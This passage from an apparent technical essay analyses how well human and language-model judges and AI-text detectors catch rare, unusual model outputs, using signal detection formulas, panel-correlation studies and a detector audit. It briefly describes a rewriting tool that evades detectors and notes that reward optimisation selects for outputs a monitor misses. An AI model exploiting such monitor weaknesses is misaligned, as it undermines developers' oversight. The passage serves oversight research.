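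Trained professionals also miss more targets when the targets are rare. Only three or four women in every 1,000 screened in North America are likely to have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 positive and 50 negative cases into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases as a single set. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in the clinic than in this set, where half the cases were positive.

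Part of this shift is what the formula recommends if both errors are equally bad. The shift does harm in screening because a missed cancer is far worse than a second look. A stricter threshold isn't the whole explanation, though. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* also mentions that people may stop searching too soon. A rater who has read 200 ordinary replies may likewise skim the next one and never reach the odd sentence.

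Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift, by about one standard deviation, in studies that told observers after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that no target was present. Developers who train raters with feedback on known faults should therefore make those faults common in the training set.

Without feedback, people may drift the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people classified items one at a time and, as one category became rare, began to include milder cases in it. Raters who read single replies and never learn whether they were right are in a similar position, so they might start calling mildly unusual replies odd. No experiment described here shows which drift would be stronger.

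Remedies for missed targets mostly move the threshold. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises a test of seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback helped people find more rare targets, and these also raised false alarms. Another option is to change the penalties for errors. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, controlled how readily people in detection experiments reported a signal by changing how often signals occurred and the penalty for each kind of error, the two quantities in the formula.

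### Adding more judges

Moving a threshold can't give a panel a d' of 4 if its members have a d' of 1, but pooling their judgements might. Suppose m judges each rate how odd a reply is, and a developer averages the ratings. The gap between ordinary and OOD replies stays the same, while some of the judges' individual errors cancel. If every judge has the same d', and ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors,

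pooled d' = d' × √(m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)).

| Judges with d' = 1 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| No limit | no limit | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Sixteen independent judges would reach a d' of 4. If the judges' errors correlate at 0.3, adding more judges can't raise d' above 1.8, because averaging removes only the errors that judges don't share, as with the reward-model ensembles described earlier. The formula also assumes graded ratings. A majority vote of yes-or-no verdicts discards information, so five independent judges would reach a d' of about 1.9 instead of 2.2.

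Sorkin gives a more general formula for judges of unequal ability, which shows that even a judge who can't tell the items apart can improve the combined rating. Suppose one judge has a d' of 2, another has a d' of 0, and their errors correlate at 0.5. Subtracting half of the second judge's rating from the first's raises d' to 2.3, because it removes some of the error they share. A developer has to know the correlation to do this, and finding it requires items with known answers.

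Real teams fall short of the formula. In a change-detection experiment reported in *Dyadic interaction enhances sensitivity and shifts decision criterion*, people caught 53% of targets alone and 70% in pairs, with a false-alarm rate of about 1% in both cases. Those averages imply that d' rose from about 2.4 to 2.8. Two independent judges who combined their impressions perfectly would have reached 3.5. Pair members may have made some of the same errors, or combined their impressions badly. In Sorkin's experiments, members of larger teams also put slightly less effort into their own judgements.

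### How independent are panels of models?

Three studies have measured how often language models acting as judges make the same mistakes. Their tasks have right answers, so they don't test whether models notice OOD outputs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt. Each study converted the average correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges, m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), which is the quantity under the square root above.

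| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

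These figures may make the panels look better than they are, because they are correlations between right-or-wrong verdicts. The formula for d' needs the correlations between underlying impressions, which are usually higher. For example, when both answers are equally common, impressions that correlate at 0.5 give yes-or-no verdicts that correlate at only about 0.33.

Choosing models from different companies didn't reliably make their errors more independent. The three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different companies, and Hossain and colleagues found frontier models from different providers about as correlated as models from one provider. Mixing strong and weak models made the panel's errors more independent but didn't always make its verdicts more accurate. On one benchmark, the mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the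 panel of three frontier models. On a harder benchmark, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the frontier panel.

Agreement within such panels is weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been wrong on about 0.02%. People may not allow for this. In Sorkin's experiments, participants gave extra weight to sources whose members agreed, even when those sources were no more informative than others.

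Human panels may be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. However, that study treated the majority answer of 100 annotators as correct, so if the models all followed a convention that people did not, this would count as a shared error. The five expert raters described earlier also made fairly independent mistakes.

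This suggests adding a person to a panel of models. Suppose nine models each have a d' of 1 and their errors correlate at 0.39, giving a pooled d' of 1.48. Adding a tenth similar model raises it to 1.49. Adding a person instead, with a d' of 1 and errors independent of the models', raises it to 1.78, more than any number of similar models could reach. Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels achieve this in practice. The gain would be smaller if people and models shared mistakes, such as the outdated belief, described in earlier sections, that AI prose is always long or formal.

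### Fixing the false-alarm rate first

If developers can't specify how harmful a miss would be, they can decide how many false alarms are acceptable, set the threshold to match, and measure the share of unusual outputs the evaluator catches. Jabarian and Imas (2025) took this approach in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago audit of four AI-text detectors, with human writing as the reference. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels, and had each of four language models write 1,992 counterparts. The table shows the share of AI passages that three commercial detectors missed under each cap on false alarms, with the language models ordered from easiest to hardest to detect.

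| Cap on false alarms | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0–2.1% | 7.5–51.3% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.05–0.3% | 0.4–13.7% | 0.2–2.9% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% |

The fourth detector, an open-source classifier trained on GPT-2's output, missed more than 90% of AI text even when false alarms were capped at 10%. GPTZero's sudden drop in detection shows why the order of the steps matters. It wrongly flagged 0.71% of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that those passages scored at the top of its scale. If so, no threshold could bring false alarms below 0.5% without also letting all the AI text through. GPTZero therefore looks excellent only to developers who can accept a 1% false alarm rate.

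The audit is too small to test the strictest cap, 0.01%. One false alarm in its 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, five times the cap, and Pangram and OriginalityAI both had that rate in that row. Testing a cap takes many ordinary items, because even with no false alarms in 3,000 of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.1%. Jabarian and Imas also tuned the thresholds on the corpus they used for scoring, which slightly favours the detectors.

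The share of flags that are correct still depends on how common AI passages are. If 1% of incoming passages were by AI, Pangram with its false positive rate capped at 1% would catch nearly all of them, but only half its flags would be correct. With the 0.5% cap, two-thirds would be. The audit's cost figures also need adjusting for the base rate. Its figure for Pangram, 2.3 cents per AI passage caught, is the fee for one passage divided by the hit rate, which assumes that every passage checked is by AI. If only one in 100 is, the cost rises to about $2.30.

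A cap on the false-alarm rate is particularly useful for faults that nobody has foreseen, because a developer can set it without any examples of the fault. The false-alarm rate depends only on the reference distribution, which the developer can sample, but the hit rate depends on what the OOD outputs turn out to be like. In the audit, running the AI passages through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to evade detectors, raised GPTZero's miss rate to about half or more in most categories, while Pangram's stayed at 5% or below. The human passages were not rewritten, so a developer who tracked only the false-alarm rate would not have seen this difference.

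### What the flag is for

The acceptable error rates depend on what happens after an output is flagged. The figures in this table are rough and based on an assumed OOD rate of 1%.

| Use of a flag | False alarms it tolerates | Misses it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the output | about 0.1% | many, if other safeguards exist |
| Sending it to a second rater | 1 to 5% | about a third |
| Lowering its reward | 10 to 30% | very few |
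| Collecting new labels | 30% or more | about half |

Blocking can tolerate the fewest false alarms, because each one takes a good reply away from a user. A service that accepts the loss of one ordinary reply in 1,000 would catch 82% of OOD replies if its detector had a d' of 4, but only 14% if the d' were 2. No method examined in earlier sections comes near a d' of 4 on faults absent from its training, so automatic blocking suits known and obvious faults. The service should accept more false blocks if a missed output could do serious harm.

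When a second rater checks each flag, a false alarm takes only a few minutes of work. Suppose 1% of 10,000 replies are OOD, and the first evaluator has a d' of 2 and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary replies. It flags 559 replies, of which 64 are OOD. The second rater therefore sees a base rate of 11% instead of 1%, which should weaken the tendency to miss rare targets. If the second rater has the same ability and threshold but makes independent errors, 41 OOD replies and 25 ordinary ones remain, so 62% of the final flags are correct. A second rater who makes the same mistakes as the first would confirm far more of the false alarms. Nobody rechecks the 36 OOD replies that the first evaluator missed, so the first evaluator should flag replies even when the evidence is weak.

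The base rate is different when flags are used to lower rewards, because selection makes unfamiliar responses more common among the winners. In the opening section's example, 1% of candidates were unfamiliar, but an unfamiliar response won 54% of the time when there were 1,000 candidates. The evaluator with a d' of 1, whose flags are right 2% of the time among all candidates, would be right 72% of the time among those winners. False alarms do little harm on average, since wrongly discarding 10% of the ordinary candidates lowers the expected quality of the best one by only about 0.03 standard deviations. They do more harm when the best answer is sound but unusual, because a detector tends to discard such answers. Misses do more harm here than in any other use, because optimisation selects for them. A detector that removes 69% of unfamiliar candidates leaves as many in a pool of 3,200 as there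 would be in a pool of 1,000 without it.

Choosing which replies to label is the use that tolerates errors best, because a false alarm only leads to labelling an ordinary reply, and that label is still useful training data. A developer who labels replies at random needs about 100 labels to find one OOD reply. Labelling only flagged replies reduces this to about 45 for the evaluator with a d' of 1, and to about nine for the evaluator with a d' of 2 and a 5% false-alarm rate. Some unflagged replies should still be labelled so that the developer can estimate the miss rate. This estimate requires many labels, since 1,000 replies passed by the better evaluator would contain only about four OOD ones.
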